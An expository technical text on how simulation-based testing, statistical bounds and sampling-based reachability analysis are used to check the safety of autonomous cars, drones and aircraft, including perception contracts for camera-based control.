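Tree search builds the sequence piece by piece. A *rapidly exploring random tree* stores the states that earlier runs have reached. At each step, it picks a random target state, finds the nearest stored state, and applies a disturbance that moves the system from there towards the target. It then adds the new state to the tree so that later runs can start from it. A blog post by the Stanford AI Lab describes how this method found failures of an adaptive cruise control system that involved complicated movements of the car in front. The simulator must be able to restart from a stored state, and the tree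 can become too large if failures take a long time to develop.

*Monte Carlo tree search* starts every simulation from the initial state and divides its simulations between branches that have brought the system close to failure and branches it has rarely tried. In one application to aircraft collision avoidance, the testers could not see the simulator's state and controlled only the seed of its random number generator.

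Reinforcement learning trains an adversary, often a neural network, to choose the next disturbance, such as whether the car in front brakes, based on the current state. The adversary is rewarded for bringing the system closer to failure. It can work over long runs and handle a simulator that is itself random. However, training it takes many simulations, and Corso and colleagues call the procedures complex and sometimes brittle.

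### Finding the most likely failure

A search for any failure often returns an unrealistic one, in which every pedestrian and driver behaves as badly as possible. Engineers learn more from failures that are likely to occur. If they have a probability model of the disturbances, they can search for the most probable sequence of disturbances that causes a failure.

Suppose either one gust of 4 standard deviations or two successive gusts of 2.5 standard deviations would push a drone into a wall. If the gusts are independent and normally distributed, the probability density of a sequence is proportional to e^(−S/2), where S is the sum of the squared gusts in standard deviations. S is 16 for the single gust and 12.5 for the pair, so the pair is about 5.8 times as likely.

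*Adaptive stress testing* uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely failure. An adversary chooses the disturbances and receives the logarithm of each one's probability as its reward, with a penalty if the run ends without a failure. Since logarithms turn products into sums, the failure with the highest total reward is the most likely one. Its probability can still be a small part of the total probability of failure, because thousands of slightly less likely sequences may also end in a crash.

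### Why an unsuccessful search proves nothing

A search that finds no violation does not show that the system is safe. The optimiser may have got stuck, or the robustness values may not have indicated that a failure was near. Suppose the braking software crashes when two particular warning messages arrive within a millisecond of each other. In all other runs the car stops with metres to spare, and bringing the messages closer together does not change that distance until the software crashes.

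One measure of how thoroughly a search has covered the possible disturbances is *dispersion*, the radius of the largest ball in the space of disturbances that contains no tested point. But a grid with only ten values for each of ten disturbance variables has 10 billion points, and a failure may still lie between them. Stanford AI Lab lists as an open question how sure one can be that a system is safe when a search has found no failure.

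Ten thousand passing runs from an optimiser's search for failures provide little evidence of how often the system will fail in operation. The optimiser chooses each run based on the results of earlier ones, so the runs are not a random sample of the conditions the system will meet.

### What a series of passes shows

A random sample does allow a calculation. Suppose each run fails with probability ε, independently of the others. The probability that N runs all pass is then (1 − ε)^N, and if the true failure rate is higher than ε, this probability is even lower. So if N is large enough that

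(1 − ε)^N ≤ δ

and all N runs pass, we can state with confidence 1 − δ that the failure rate is below ε. Solving for N gives N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, the required number of independent runs without failure, N, is 299, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05 and 0.99²⁹⁸ is just over it. For a small failure-rate limit ε, N is close to 3/ε at the same confidence level. The confidence level describes the test procedure. If the true rate were 1 per cent or more, a series of 299 runs would have at most a 1 in 20 chance of producing no failures. If one run fails, the same claim requires 473 runs in total.

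The bound does not depend on the system's complexity or number of state variables, but it does require independent runs of an unchanged system. Engineers who fix a failure and start again can count the earlier passes only if they argue that the fix has not introduced new faults. The bound is also much weaker than a proof, since a system that fails on average once in 200 runs still has a 22 per cent chance of passing all 299.

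### How many miles would be enough?

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, applied this bound to autonomous cars. In 2013, US roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Treating each mile as a run gives

ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. After one death, the total would rise to about 435 million miles.

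Measuring the rate or proving a modest improvement requires much greater distances. The table shows the figures Kalra and Paddock calculated for three human benchmarks. All use 95 per cent confidence, and the last row also requires an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

| Miles needed to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
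| Rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20 per cent better than the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

RAND's 2016 report "Driving to Safety" concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate the safety of autonomous cars before they went on sale. At the time, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

Google's project became Waymo, which now runs a driverless taxi service and had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That works out at about three crashes instead of 58. Chance matters with so few crashes, but even the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval is about nine, still a reduction of around 85 per cent. It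 takes far fewer miles to establish a large improvement in a fairly common event than to establish the 20 per cent improvement in deaths that Kalra and Paddock considered.

The question about deaths is still hard to answer, partly because Waymo's published comparison counts fatal and serious-injury crashes together. If none of the three crashes was fatal, the zero-failure bound would put the rate of fatal crashes below 1.10 per 100 million miles. If one was fatal, the bound would be 1.75. The human benchmark has also changed, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a US rate of 1.34 for 2022. The distance driven so far is therefore enough to show a rate below that benchmark only if none of the three crashes was fatal. The national rate is also a rough standard, because it includes motorways and rural roads. Waymo advises against using it and compares itself with human drivers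 on surface streets in its own cities.

Injuries are common enough for firmer conclusions. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison after only 7.1 million miles found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes, close to the 82 per cent that Waymo now reports. A separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation funded by insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes and 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind that a person would normally report to the police. The researchers had to judge whether each incident belonged in the second category. They could not calculate a rate for any other company, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

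Kalra and Paddock's argument about timing still holds. Waymo collected almost all this evidence after it began carrying passengers, and it uses other methods to decide whether to release new software. The miles also come from a series of software versions, so the result is an average across them and may not describe the latest one.

### Making failures more common on purpose

Simulated miles cost less than real ones, but estimating a failure rate of one in a million by plain sampling still takes many millions of runs. *Importance sampling* reduces the number of runs by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur in practice and giving each failure less weight to compensate.

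Let p(x) be the probability density of the conditions x in normal operation, and q(x) the density from which the program draws its tests, called the *proposal distribution*. The estimated failure rate is

(1/N) × the sum of p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) over all runs that failed

In the car example, every collision involves a long delay and weak brakes. Suppose the program tests only delays of 0.06 to 0.1 seconds and decelerations of 7 to 7.2 m/s². These ranges make up 8 per cent of the possible conditions, so each collision has a weight of 0.08. About 253 of 1,000 runs will end in a collision, which gives an estimate of 253 × 0.08 / 1,000, or 2.0 per cent. The standard error is 0.11 percentage points, compared with 0.45 for 1,000 runs of ordinary sampling, which would need about 16 times as many runs for the same precision.

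The ideal proposal would draw only failures, in proportion to how likely they are. Constructing it would require knowing all the failures and the failure rate, so practical methods approximate it from the failures they find.

### When the proposal misses a failure

Suppose the car's software also has a fault that makes it crash at decelerations above 7.97 m/s², which occur in 3 per cent of runs. The true failure rate is now 5.0 per cent, but the program never tests those conditions, so its estimate stays at 2.0 per cent. The standard error remains small, and more runs would reduce it further without correcting the estimate.

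Testing the neglected conditions very rarely is hardly better. If the program draws them a thousand times less often than they occur, 1,000 runs will miss them 97 per cent of the time. In the other 3 per cent, a single failure has a weight of 1,000 and pushes the estimated failure rate above 100 per cent. Over many repetitions the estimates are correct on average, but nearly all of them are wrong. Corso and colleagues recommend checking for very large weights, which indicate a poor proposal, but this check cannot detect failures that the program has never drawn.

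A *defensive mixture* protects against this by drawing part of the sample from the distribution of normal operation. If the program draws a fraction α from the dangerous region and the rest from normal operation, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). With α = 0.5, about 15 of 1,000 runs would reveal the software fault. Each would have a weight of 2, so together they would add the missing 3 percentage points to the estimate.

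Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use this limit on the weights to derive an upper bound on the failure rate that holds with a chosen confidence after a finite number of runs. They start with a set of states that are safe according to a simplified model and estimate how often a more realistic simulation fails from there. In one test, the simplified model assumed that a car could brake at 8 m/s² to avoid the car ahead, but the simulated car could brake at only 3 m/s². The simulated car failed from 0.845 per cent of the starting states, nearly all of them close to the edge of the set. The program learned to concentrate its tests in this region. The gap between the bound and the true rate then shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of runs. With ordinary sampling it shrank in proportion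 to 1/√N, so a tenfold increase in runs cut it only about threefold.

The benefit was smaller for a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, because the learned region missed some of the failures. Dietrich and colleagues drew only 15 per cent of their tests from that region. After a million runs, their upper bound on the failure rate was 1.38 per cent, compared with 1.43 per cent for the ordinary bound. The true rate was about 1.37 per cent.

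### Statistical model checking

*Statistical model checking* uses a random sample of runs to estimate how likely a system is to satisfy a formally stated requirement, such as "the car never stops more than once". It can also test whether the failure rate is below a given limit. In both cases, the user specifies the acceptable risk of a wrong answer.

*Hoeffding's inequality* can be used to choose the number of runs. It states that the probability that an estimate from N runs is off by t or more is at most 2e^(−2Nt²). Estimating the failure rate to within 1 percentage point at 95 per cent confidence therefore takes about 18,400 runs. This is far more than the 299 above because the inequality holds for any failure rate and any number of observed failures. With 1,000 runs, the guaranteed precision at the same confidence is 4.3 percentage points.

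Each new driving scenario normally requires a new set of simulations. In *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026) avoid much of this work by simulating short road sections once and combining the results. The sections are a straight road, a curve, an intersection and a roundabout.

Suppose the requirement allows a car at most one stop on a route that consists of a straight road followed by an intersection. On the straight road, 80 per cent of runs contain no stop and 20 per cent contain one. At the intersection, 70 per cent contain none, 25 per cent contain one and 5 per cent contain more than one. A car may stop once at the intersection only if it did not stop on the straight road, so the probability of meeting the requirement is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90. A small automaton keeps track of the stops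 so far, and the same method works for other requirements that depend on what happened earlier.

Cars may also arrive at the intersection faster than they did in the separate simulations. Importance sampling corrects for this. If 20 per cent of cars leave the straight road at a certain speed but only 10 per cent of the intersection runs started at that speed, each of those runs counts twice. The correction fails if cars arrive in states from which no intersection run started. It also assumes that the controller reacts only to the current state.

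Pomalapally and colleagues tested a neural driving controller on seven routes and four requirements. Within 15 minutes, their method produced 14.6 times as many simulation runs as direct simulation of whole routes. Its average error was 0.029, compared with 0.039 for direct simulation. Much of this advantage came from running the four building blocks in parallel. When the 15 minutes were divided among the blocks, the method's error was 0.038, practically equal to that of direct simulation. The method saves time by reusing one set of runs for all seven routes, while direct simulation needed 15 minutes for each.

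These errors measure how far each method's estimate was from its own result with a larger sample, so they exclude any systematic error from combining the blocks. With the larger samples, the two methods differed by 0.039 on average. The largest gap was 0.116, for a requirement about sustained steering on a route with its sections in random order. Pomalapally and colleagues attribute this gap to a poor match between the states in which cars left one section and the states in which simulations of the next section began. Errors of this size are acceptable for comparing early designs but too large for estimating a failure rate of one in a million.

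### The simulator and the mix of conditions

The confidence level of a simulated test accounts only for random sampling error. If the simulator's brakes are stronger than the real ones, more runs will make the estimated failure rate more precise but won't correct the error caused by the brakes. A simulated failure can also be an artefact of the simulator, so engineers have to check whether the real system would behave in the same way.

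The distribution of conditions matters just as much to the estimate, whereas a worst-case proof needs only their bounds. If the braking car's deceleration really lies between 7 and 7.5 m/s² instead of between 7 and 8, the collision rate doubles to 4.1 per cent. The figure of 2.0 per cent also assumes that delay and braking strength are independent. If cold weather affects both, so that the longest delays always coincide with the weakest brakes, the collision rate rises to 9.5 per cent, even though the distribution of each quantity is unchanged.

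Testing on real roads needs no simulator, but it samples only the conditions that occur on those roads. Waymo's cities get hardly any snow, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that its cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo's crash record is therefore no evidence about driverless cars on a snowy country road, however many miles it covers.

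## What finitely many runs reveal about a reachable set

Random runs can show where a system goes as well as how often it fails. A program draws starting states and disturbances at random, simulates each run up to the time of interest, and fits a shape around the final states. This method needs only a simulator, but the resulting shape is not an over-approximation. After the car has braked fully for one second, the smallest possible gap is 24 m, and only a car that starts with a gap of exactly 40 m and a speed of exactly 20 m/s reaches it. Random sampling practically never picks that corner of the starting set, so a box drawn tightly around the sampled final states is practically always slightly too small.

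Two kinds of guarantee limit this error. Under a *probability guarantee*, a new random run will rarely end outside the estimated set. Under a *distance guarantee*, the estimated and true sets are nowhere more than a given distance apart. A probability guarantee takes a few hundred runs, while a distance guarantee can take trillions.

### Bounding the probability that a new run falls outside

*Scenario optimisation* derives the set and its guarantee from the same runs. The user chooses a family of shapes, such as boxes, and the program finds the smallest one that contains every sampled final state. In two dimensions a box has four sides and each side touches one run, so at most four runs determine the box. A new run falls outside only if it is more extreme than one of these. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*,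 give the general formula. For N runs and a shape with p adjustable numbers, the probability that a new run falls outside is at most ε, with confidence 1 − β, if

the sum over i from 0 to p − 1 of C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. The left side is the probability of fewer than p failures in N runs when each run fails with probability ε. With ε and β both at 1 per cent, a box in two dimensions has p = 4 and needs 1,001 runs. A box in six dimensions has p = 12 and needs about 2,100. The formula requires the constraints to be convex in the adjustable numbers, as they are for a box.

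The user can also discard the most extreme runs to obtain a smaller set with a weaker guarantee. In one example, Dietrich and colleagues discarded 3,231 of 72,347 runs, or 4.5 per cent. They could still limit the probability that a new run would fall outside the set to 5 per cent, with a one-in-a-billion chance that this limit was wrong.

In the *holdout test*, the program constructs a set by any method, then draws fresh runs and counts how many end outside it. Since the set no longer changes, each fresh run is an independent trial with two outcomes, and the zero-failure bound applies. If 459 runs all end inside, the probability that a run ends outside is below 1 per cent, with 99 per cent confidence. If one of them ends outside, the same claim takes 662 runs in total. These figures hold for any number of state variables. Engineers who enlarge the set after a failure need new runs to test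 it again.

Setting runs aside for testing can give a better bound than using them all to fit the set. In *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025) split 3,000 runs of a chaotic oscillator between fitting and testing, again with a one-in-a-billion chance of error. The bound was 1.8 per cent with 1,500 runs for each. It rose to 78 per cent with only 10 runs for fitting, because the set was so small, and to 87 per cent with only 10 for testing, even though all 10 ended inside the set.

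A version of scenario optimisation for non-convex shapes used all 3,000 runs for fitting and gave a bound of 3.5 per cent. It had to refit the set with each run left out in turn, which took 22 minutes instead of 10 to 15 seconds. For a drone model with six state variables, it took five and a half hours to give a bound of 5.1 per cent, while the best holdout split gave 1.9 per cent in under a minute.

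### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* adjusts the size of an existing estimate, in four steps:

1. Define a score that measures how far a final state lies outside the estimated set, with negative values inside.
2. Choose an acceptable error rate α before looking at any new data.
3. Draw K fresh runs and rank their scores from lowest to highest.
4. Take the score with rank (K + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and move the boundary of the set to that score.

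With 99 runs and an allowed error rate of α = 5 per cent, conformal prediction uses the 95th lowest score as its bound. A new run's score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th when added to the others, so it has a 95 per cent chance of being no higher than that bound. Because this argument does not depend on how the system works, the method suits systems with learned components. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and Yu, 2024) surveys its use for checking finished designs and for control.

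The 95 per cent is an average over all possible samples of 99 runs. About one sample in twenty gives a set containing less than 91 per cent of future runs. Guaranteeing the coverage of a particular set with high confidence requires more runs or a more cautious rank.

Conformal prediction can also shrink a set that is already better than required. In a test with 1,047 runs and an error rate of 5 per cent, Krasowski, Arcak and Dietrich found that it cut the area of an accurate ellipse by 3.2 units, compared with 0.2 for scenario optimisation. This is undesirable in a safety analysis because the smaller set omits reachable states that the original contained. Krasowski and colleagues recommend the holdout test or scenario optimisation for guarantees about a particular set.

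All these methods assume that future runs come from the same distribution as the sampled ones. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) extends scenario optimisation to allow for small errors in the sampled runs and for future distributions that differ from the original, up to a distance the user has to choose.

### How a small probability can hide a large distance

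If the car's brakes fail completely in one run out of a thousand, there is a 63 per cent chance that 459 test runs include no such failure. An estimated set that contains only the states reached with working brakes then passes the test, and the resulting claim is correct, since new runs fall outside the set only 0.1 per cent of the time. But after one second, a car without brakes is travelling 8 m/s faster than it would be with them, far outside the estimated set.

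Excluding such errors requires a bound on the *Hausdorff distance* between the estimated and true reachable sets. This distance is at most r if every point of each set lies within r of the other set. A probability guarantee can imply a distance guarantee only if every neighbourhood in the true set receives a reasonable share of the runs. Otherwise the estimate can omit a whole neighbourhood that runs almost never reach and still satisfy the probability guarantee.

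*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, July 2026) shows how many runs a distance guarantee requires under favourable conditions. There is no disturbance, so the starting state determines the final state. The velocities at two states differ by at most L times the distance between the states, so trajectories again spread by at most a factor of e^(LT) over a time T. Each point of the starting set belongs to a ball of radius r₀ that lies entirely within the set, which rules out thin spikes and sharp corners. Finally, every part of the starting set receives at least a fixed fraction of the runs it would receive under uniform sampling.

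Let n be the number of state variables and R the radius of a ball with the same volume as the starting set. Liu and colleagues proved that with fewer than

e^(nLT) (R/r)ⁿ / 2^(n+1) · ln(1/(2δ))

independent runs, every method of estimation fails on at least one system that meets these conditions. Failing means that the estimate is wrong by more than r with a probability above δ. The theorem applies if R is at least 4r₀ and r is at most e^(LT) r₀ / 2^((n+1)/n).

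With LT = 1, R/r = 10 and δ = 1 per cent, the formula gives about 360 runs for two state variables, 67,000 for four, 12 million for six and 8 × 10¹³ for twelve. Each additional variable multiplies the number of runs by 13.6. At a million runs per second, the simulations for twelve variables would take two and a half years.

These are minimum figures. Liu and colleagues also derived a number of runs that is always sufficient, which is about 6 × 10¹³ for six variables and uniform sampling. This number depends on r in almost the same way as the minimum, but the two are so far apart that an engineer can't use either to decide how many runs to do.

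### Two systems that most runs cannot tell apart

The proof uses two starting sets, each the same large ball with a small hole in a different place. All distances grow by a factor of e^(LT) during the run, so a hole with a radius slightly more than 2r/e^(LT) grows to a radius of more than 2r. The two reachable sets are therefore more than 2r apart, and no estimate can be within r of both.

A run can distinguish the two sets only if it starts where the other set has its hole. In the example with six variables, this happens about once in 6.3 million runs. Without such a run, the data look the same in both cases, and no method can do better than guessing. Half of these guesses are wrong, so to keep the risk of error at 1 per cent, at most 2 per cent of samples may lack such a run. Each sample must therefore contain about 25 million runs. The theorem gives half that number because of a simplification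 in its proof.

A cautious method could fill in both holes and so never omit a reachable state. Its estimate would be safe but conservative, and still wrong by more than r. The theorem therefore allows safe estimates, but it rules out estimates that are both safe and accurate unless there are enough runs or the method has other information.

*Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from October, extended the analysis to starting sets with corners, whose thin regions are harder still to sample. A small circle centred on the edge of a disc lies about half inside the disc. At the tip of a 15° corner, only 1/24 of the circle lies inside, so far fewer runs start there. The corner of a six-dimensional box fills only 1/64 of a small ball around it. If the class of starting sets includes corners this sharp, the minimum number of runs for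 the six-variable example rises from 12 million to about 790 million.

Uneven sampling has a similar effect. In the July paper, Liu and colleagues started a simple system from a disc of radius 1 and estimated the reachable set from a million runs. With uniform sampling, the average error was 0.007. When the density of starting points fell to zero towards the edge, in proportion to the fourth power of the distance from it, the error was 0.18. Runs could still start in every part of the disc, but too few started near the edge.

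### When fewer runs are enough

The minimum describes the hardest system in the class, and many real systems are easier. The factor e^(LT) comes from assuming that trajectories move apart as fast as L allows, but L is also large for a system that rotates quickly without spreading out. The October paper replaces L with a constant μ that measures only how fast trajectories separate and is negative if they converge. In one test system, trajectories spiral inwards with L = 4.1 and μ = −1. After two time units, the error had fallen to 13 per cent of its initial value, while the bound based on L allowed it to be 3,800 times its initial value. For a square starting set and a fixed accuracy, the number of runs required fell from about 30,000 at the start to about 100 after 2.75 time units.

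The lower bound also applies only to methods that use nothing but the final states of independent runs. The two systems in the proof have the same equations of motion and differ only in their starting sets. Engineers normally specify the starting set in a safety analysis, so they already know what distinguishes the two systems. But if they know little about the equations, a different argument gives similar numbers.

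A program may also use earlier runs to choose its starting states, a case the theorem does not cover. Liu and colleagues tried this on simulated robot arms with two, three and four links, which have four, six and eight state variables because each joint has an angle and a speed. Their method was *adversarial sampling*, which Lew and Pavone introduced in *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis* (2020). After a first batch of runs, the program shifts each starting state in the direction that moves its final state farther from the others, then simulates again. The estimate is the convex hull of all the final states.

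With 3,000 runs, adversarial sampling reduced the error by 39, 36 and 31 per cent for the three arms. The October paper repeated the experiment with a simplified version of the method that does not need derivatives of the simulator. This version reduced the error by 59, 21 and 13 per cent, but did slightly worse than independent sampling with 100 runs or fewer. The table shows the factor by which the number of runs must increase to halve the error, calculated from the rates of improvement in the two papers.

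| State variables | Independent, July | Adversarial, July | Independent, October | Adversarial, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| 6 | 27 | 13 | 15 | 11 |
| 8 | 65 | 23 | 25 | 19 |

The differences between the papers show how much the factors depend on details of the experiment, but in every column the factors rise with the number of variables. They remain below the worst-case factors of 16, 64 and 256 for independent sampling. Nobody knows the arms' true reachable sets, so in the October paper Liu and colleagues measured the error against 2,000 other sampled final states. Any part of a reachable set that contained none of these states would not count towards the error.

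### How a Lipschitz constant turns runs into proof

If engineers know a *Lipschitz constant* L for the system, they can extend each run to nearby starting states, as Liu and Mallada do for recurrent sets. They cover the starting set with small cells, simulate a run of length T from the centre of each, and draw a ball of radius e^(LT)d around each final state, where d is the greatest distance from a cell's centre to any point in the cell. The union of these balls is an over-approximation of the set of states reachable at time T, and this guarantee does not depend on probability.

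For the braking car, L is 1 per second, so distances grow by at most a factor of 2.72 in one second. Dividing the starting rectangle into squares with sides of 0.2 gives 50 cells. No point is more than 0.141 from the centre of its cell, so the balls must have a radius of 0.384. In the cell nearest the obstacle, the simulated car ends with a gap of 24.2 m, so these 50 runs prove that the gap is at least 23.8 m, while the true minimum is 24 m. Using μ, which is 0.5 for this car, instead of L raises the proven lower bound to 23.97 m with the same runs.

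This works well in two dimensions but, as with any grid, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. Dietrich and Devonport's team show that no cleverer use of the runs can avoid this growth. Suppose a safety requirement holds at all but a fraction ε of the points in a ball of radius 1, and the safety margin changes by at most L per unit of distance (L here describes the margin, not the motion). All the violations could lie together in one smaller ball. In d dimensions, that ball has a radius of ε^(1/d), so the requirement could fail by as much as

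L ε^(1/d)

at its centre. For ε = 1 per cent, the radius is 0.1 in two dimensions, 0.46 in six and 0.68 in twelve. In high dimensions, a region with a tiny share of the volume can therefore extend across much of the space.

Limiting the worst violation to γ takes on the order of (L/γ)^d runs. A classical result from optimisation theory gives the same figure for any algorithm that can only query the function, even one that chooses each query based on earlier outputs. In the worst case, the number of runs therefore grows exponentially with d, even if sampling is adaptive or the starting set is known.

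Dietrich and colleagues conclude that converting a probability guarantee into a proof is rarely worthwhile. They argue that anyone who knows a Lipschitz constant often knows enough to compute an over-approximation with conventional methods. This seems right for large systems, but for a simulator with two or three state variables, the runs take little computation and a proof is much stronger than a probability guarantee.

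The constant must be a true upper bound. It can be estimated by comparing nearby runs, but the steepest change may lie between them, and the balls would then be too small. For neural networks, valid upper bounds take a lot of computation and are often very loose. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data* (2021) assumes a known constant and works from recorded data instead of a simulator. Its algorithm fits a linear model to the data and encloses the model's error in a zonotope, which requires the *covering radius*, the greatest distance from any relevant state and input to the nearest recorded one. If the constant and the radius are correct, the resulting sets contain the true reachable sets.

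Other kinds of knowledge can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes guarantees based on statistics, on Lipschitz constants and on the structure of the system. Monotone systems, for example, have a structure that makes two simulations enough.

### Certifying a learned backward tube

Sampling can also check the neural networks that estimate which states are already lost. In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal (2023) start with the set of states whose learned value exceeds a threshold, which the network classifies as safe. They draw random states from this set and simulate a run from each using the learned controller. A safe run shows that its starting state is not lost. A collision may mean that the state is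 lost or that the controller made a mistake. From the number of collisions, they calculate an upper bound on the unsafe share of the set, using the same formula as the holdout test.

One of Lin and Bansal's examples has three vehicles and nine state variables, too many to compute the reachable set on a grid. Of 3,684,118 runs started in one set, 731 ended in a collision, which shows with 90 per cent confidence that at least 99.979 per cent of the set is safe. Their earlier method raised the threshold for including a state until no sampled run failed, so a few bad predictions could eliminate a large part of the set. Givens and colleagues make a similar criticism of methods that correct for the worst violation. Tolerating some failures enlarged Lin and Bansal's certified set by 45 per cent but lowered the certified safe share from 99.999 to 99.974 per cent.

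They also used simulated outcomes to retrain the network, penalising it most heavily for states that it wrongly considered safe. The certified set, now with at most one unsafe state in 10,000, grew by 2.3 per cent for the three vehicles and by 9.6 per cent for a rocket landing with six state variables. When the rocket also had to avoid no-go zones, the original network yielded no certifiable set, but the retrained one yielded a set with a volume of 0.19, compared with 0.37 for the landing without such zones.

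Lin and Bansal also derived their bound from conformal prediction, but Dietrich and colleagues found a mistake in the derivation. Conformal prediction requires the error rate α to be fixed in advance, whereas Lin and Bansal set it according to the number of failures they observed. A corrected version has to allow for every possible number of failures, which raised the bound from 2.3 to 2.8 per cent in one test with 1,500 runs. The certificates do not depend on this derivation, because the holdout test justifies the same formula. Trying several thresholds adds some risk of error, but Lin and Bansal set the risk for each at 10⁻¹⁶, so the total would be negligible even for a million thresholds.

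The certificate still guarantees only a probability. In nine dimensions, a ball with one ten-thousandth of another's volume has 36 per cent of its radius, so the unsafe states could form a sizeable region. The bound also applies to states drawn at random from the set, and a vehicle in traffic may visit the unsafe ones more often. The runs do not include disturbances either. Simulating an opponent would show only that the controller is safe against that opponent, and Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work.

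*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) replaces the sampled check with a formal proof. It proves that the learned value function's residual in the Hamilton-Jacobi equation stays below a chosen limit at every state in the region of interest. The value function then gives an over-approximation and an under-approximation of the true reachable set, and both are guaranteed without a confidence level.

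## When the system sees the world through learned perception

Most of the proofs so far assume that the controller knows the state, even if a neural network chooses the action, but a driverless car has to estimate much of its state from camera images. For the braking car, a perception network would estimate the gap to the obstacle from each image, and the controller would act on that estimate.

Verifying this loop directly would require an equation that turns the state into an image. No usable equation exists, because the state does not determine the image. A gap of 25 m produces different pixels at noon, in fog and through a dirty lens. Verification would also require a definition of a correct answer, and nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) make the same point about lane markings in *Formal Verification Techniques for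 Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, and add that perception networks can have billions of parameters, far too many for current verifiers.

It is much easier to specify what the network should achieve. A lane detector, for example, should estimate the car's distance from the lane centre to within a few centimetres. In a simulator or on an instrumented test track, engineers know the true distance and can measure the error.

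### Replacing perception with a bound on its error

A *perception contract* specifies, for each true state, which estimates the perception system may return. Suppose the car's network estimates the gap to within 5 per cent of its true value, and the car needs 25 m to stop from 20 m/s. When the estimate is 26.25 m, the true gap is at least 26.25/1.05 = 25 m, so the car is safe if it brakes by then. A fixed error bound in metres would have to cover the largest error, which is 5 m at a range of 100 m, so the car would have to brake at an estimated 30 m.

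A contract has to meet two conditions. *Conformance* means that the real perception system always satisfies the contract. *Correctness* means that the closed loop is safe for every estimate the contract allows. Only conformance involves the network. Correctness is an ordinary reachability problem with a bounded disturbance. A looser contract makes conformance easier to achieve but correctness harder.

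Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, constructed a contract for a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. Their program repeats four steps:

1. Draw random states and lighting conditions, and run the real perception code on the resulting images.
2. Fit one function to the typical estimate in each state and another to the radius that contains a required share of the estimates.
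3. Compute the reachable set under this contract.
4. Stop if the set stays inside the approach corridor. If part of it leaves, split the starting states, drop the lighting conditions with the worst estimates, and begin again.

After 12 rounds, the program had found a range of lighting conditions in which every estimate allowed by the contract leads to a safe landing. It rejected most conditions with dim ambient light, except where direct sun made up for it. It also rejected some with normal ambient light, because glare hid the runway. In simulations, all 30 landings under accepted conditions stayed in the corridor, and eight of ten landings under rejected conditions left it.

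However, Li and colleagues required the contract to contain only 90 per cent of the estimates. In the 30 safe landings it contained 98.6 per cent, but each landing involved about 1,000 estimates, so an average of about 14 per landing fell outside the contract. The proof does not cover landings where this happens. The direct evidence for the real perception code is the 30 safe landings, which show with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than 10 per cent of landings fail.

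A vehicle cannot check its contract while driving, because it does not know the true state. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, therefore use the contract in reverse. Their program infers the set of true states that could have produced each estimate, and the controller acts on the most dangerous one. If the error is at most 5 per cent, an estimate of 26 m could come from any gap between 24.8 and 27.4 m, so the car would brake as if the gap were 24.8 m.

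Miao and colleagues tested this on simulated cruise control in different weather. The original system violated its safety requirement in 45 scenarios, and the correction prevented 33 of these violations. The corrected runs took 2.8 per cent longer on average. They suspect that in the other 12 scenarios the sets of possible states, which they had learned from data, did not contain the true state.

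### Treating the perception error as an opponent

Error bounds also fit into the Hamilton-Jacobi game. In Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, the opponent chooses the perception error e as well as the disturbance d. The controller π is fixed, so there is no longer a maximum over control inputs:

H = min over d and e of ∇V · f(x, π(x + e), d)

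Lin and colleagues' first example is an aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 m of the runway's centreline. A network estimates its sideways position and heading from camera images. They measured the network's errors on test images and chose bounds that covered a given share of them. For bounds covering up to 99.68 per cent of the errors, they proved that the aircraft stays on the runway for 20 seconds. With bounds covering 99.7 per cent, the original controller was unsafe, but other steering gains still worked.

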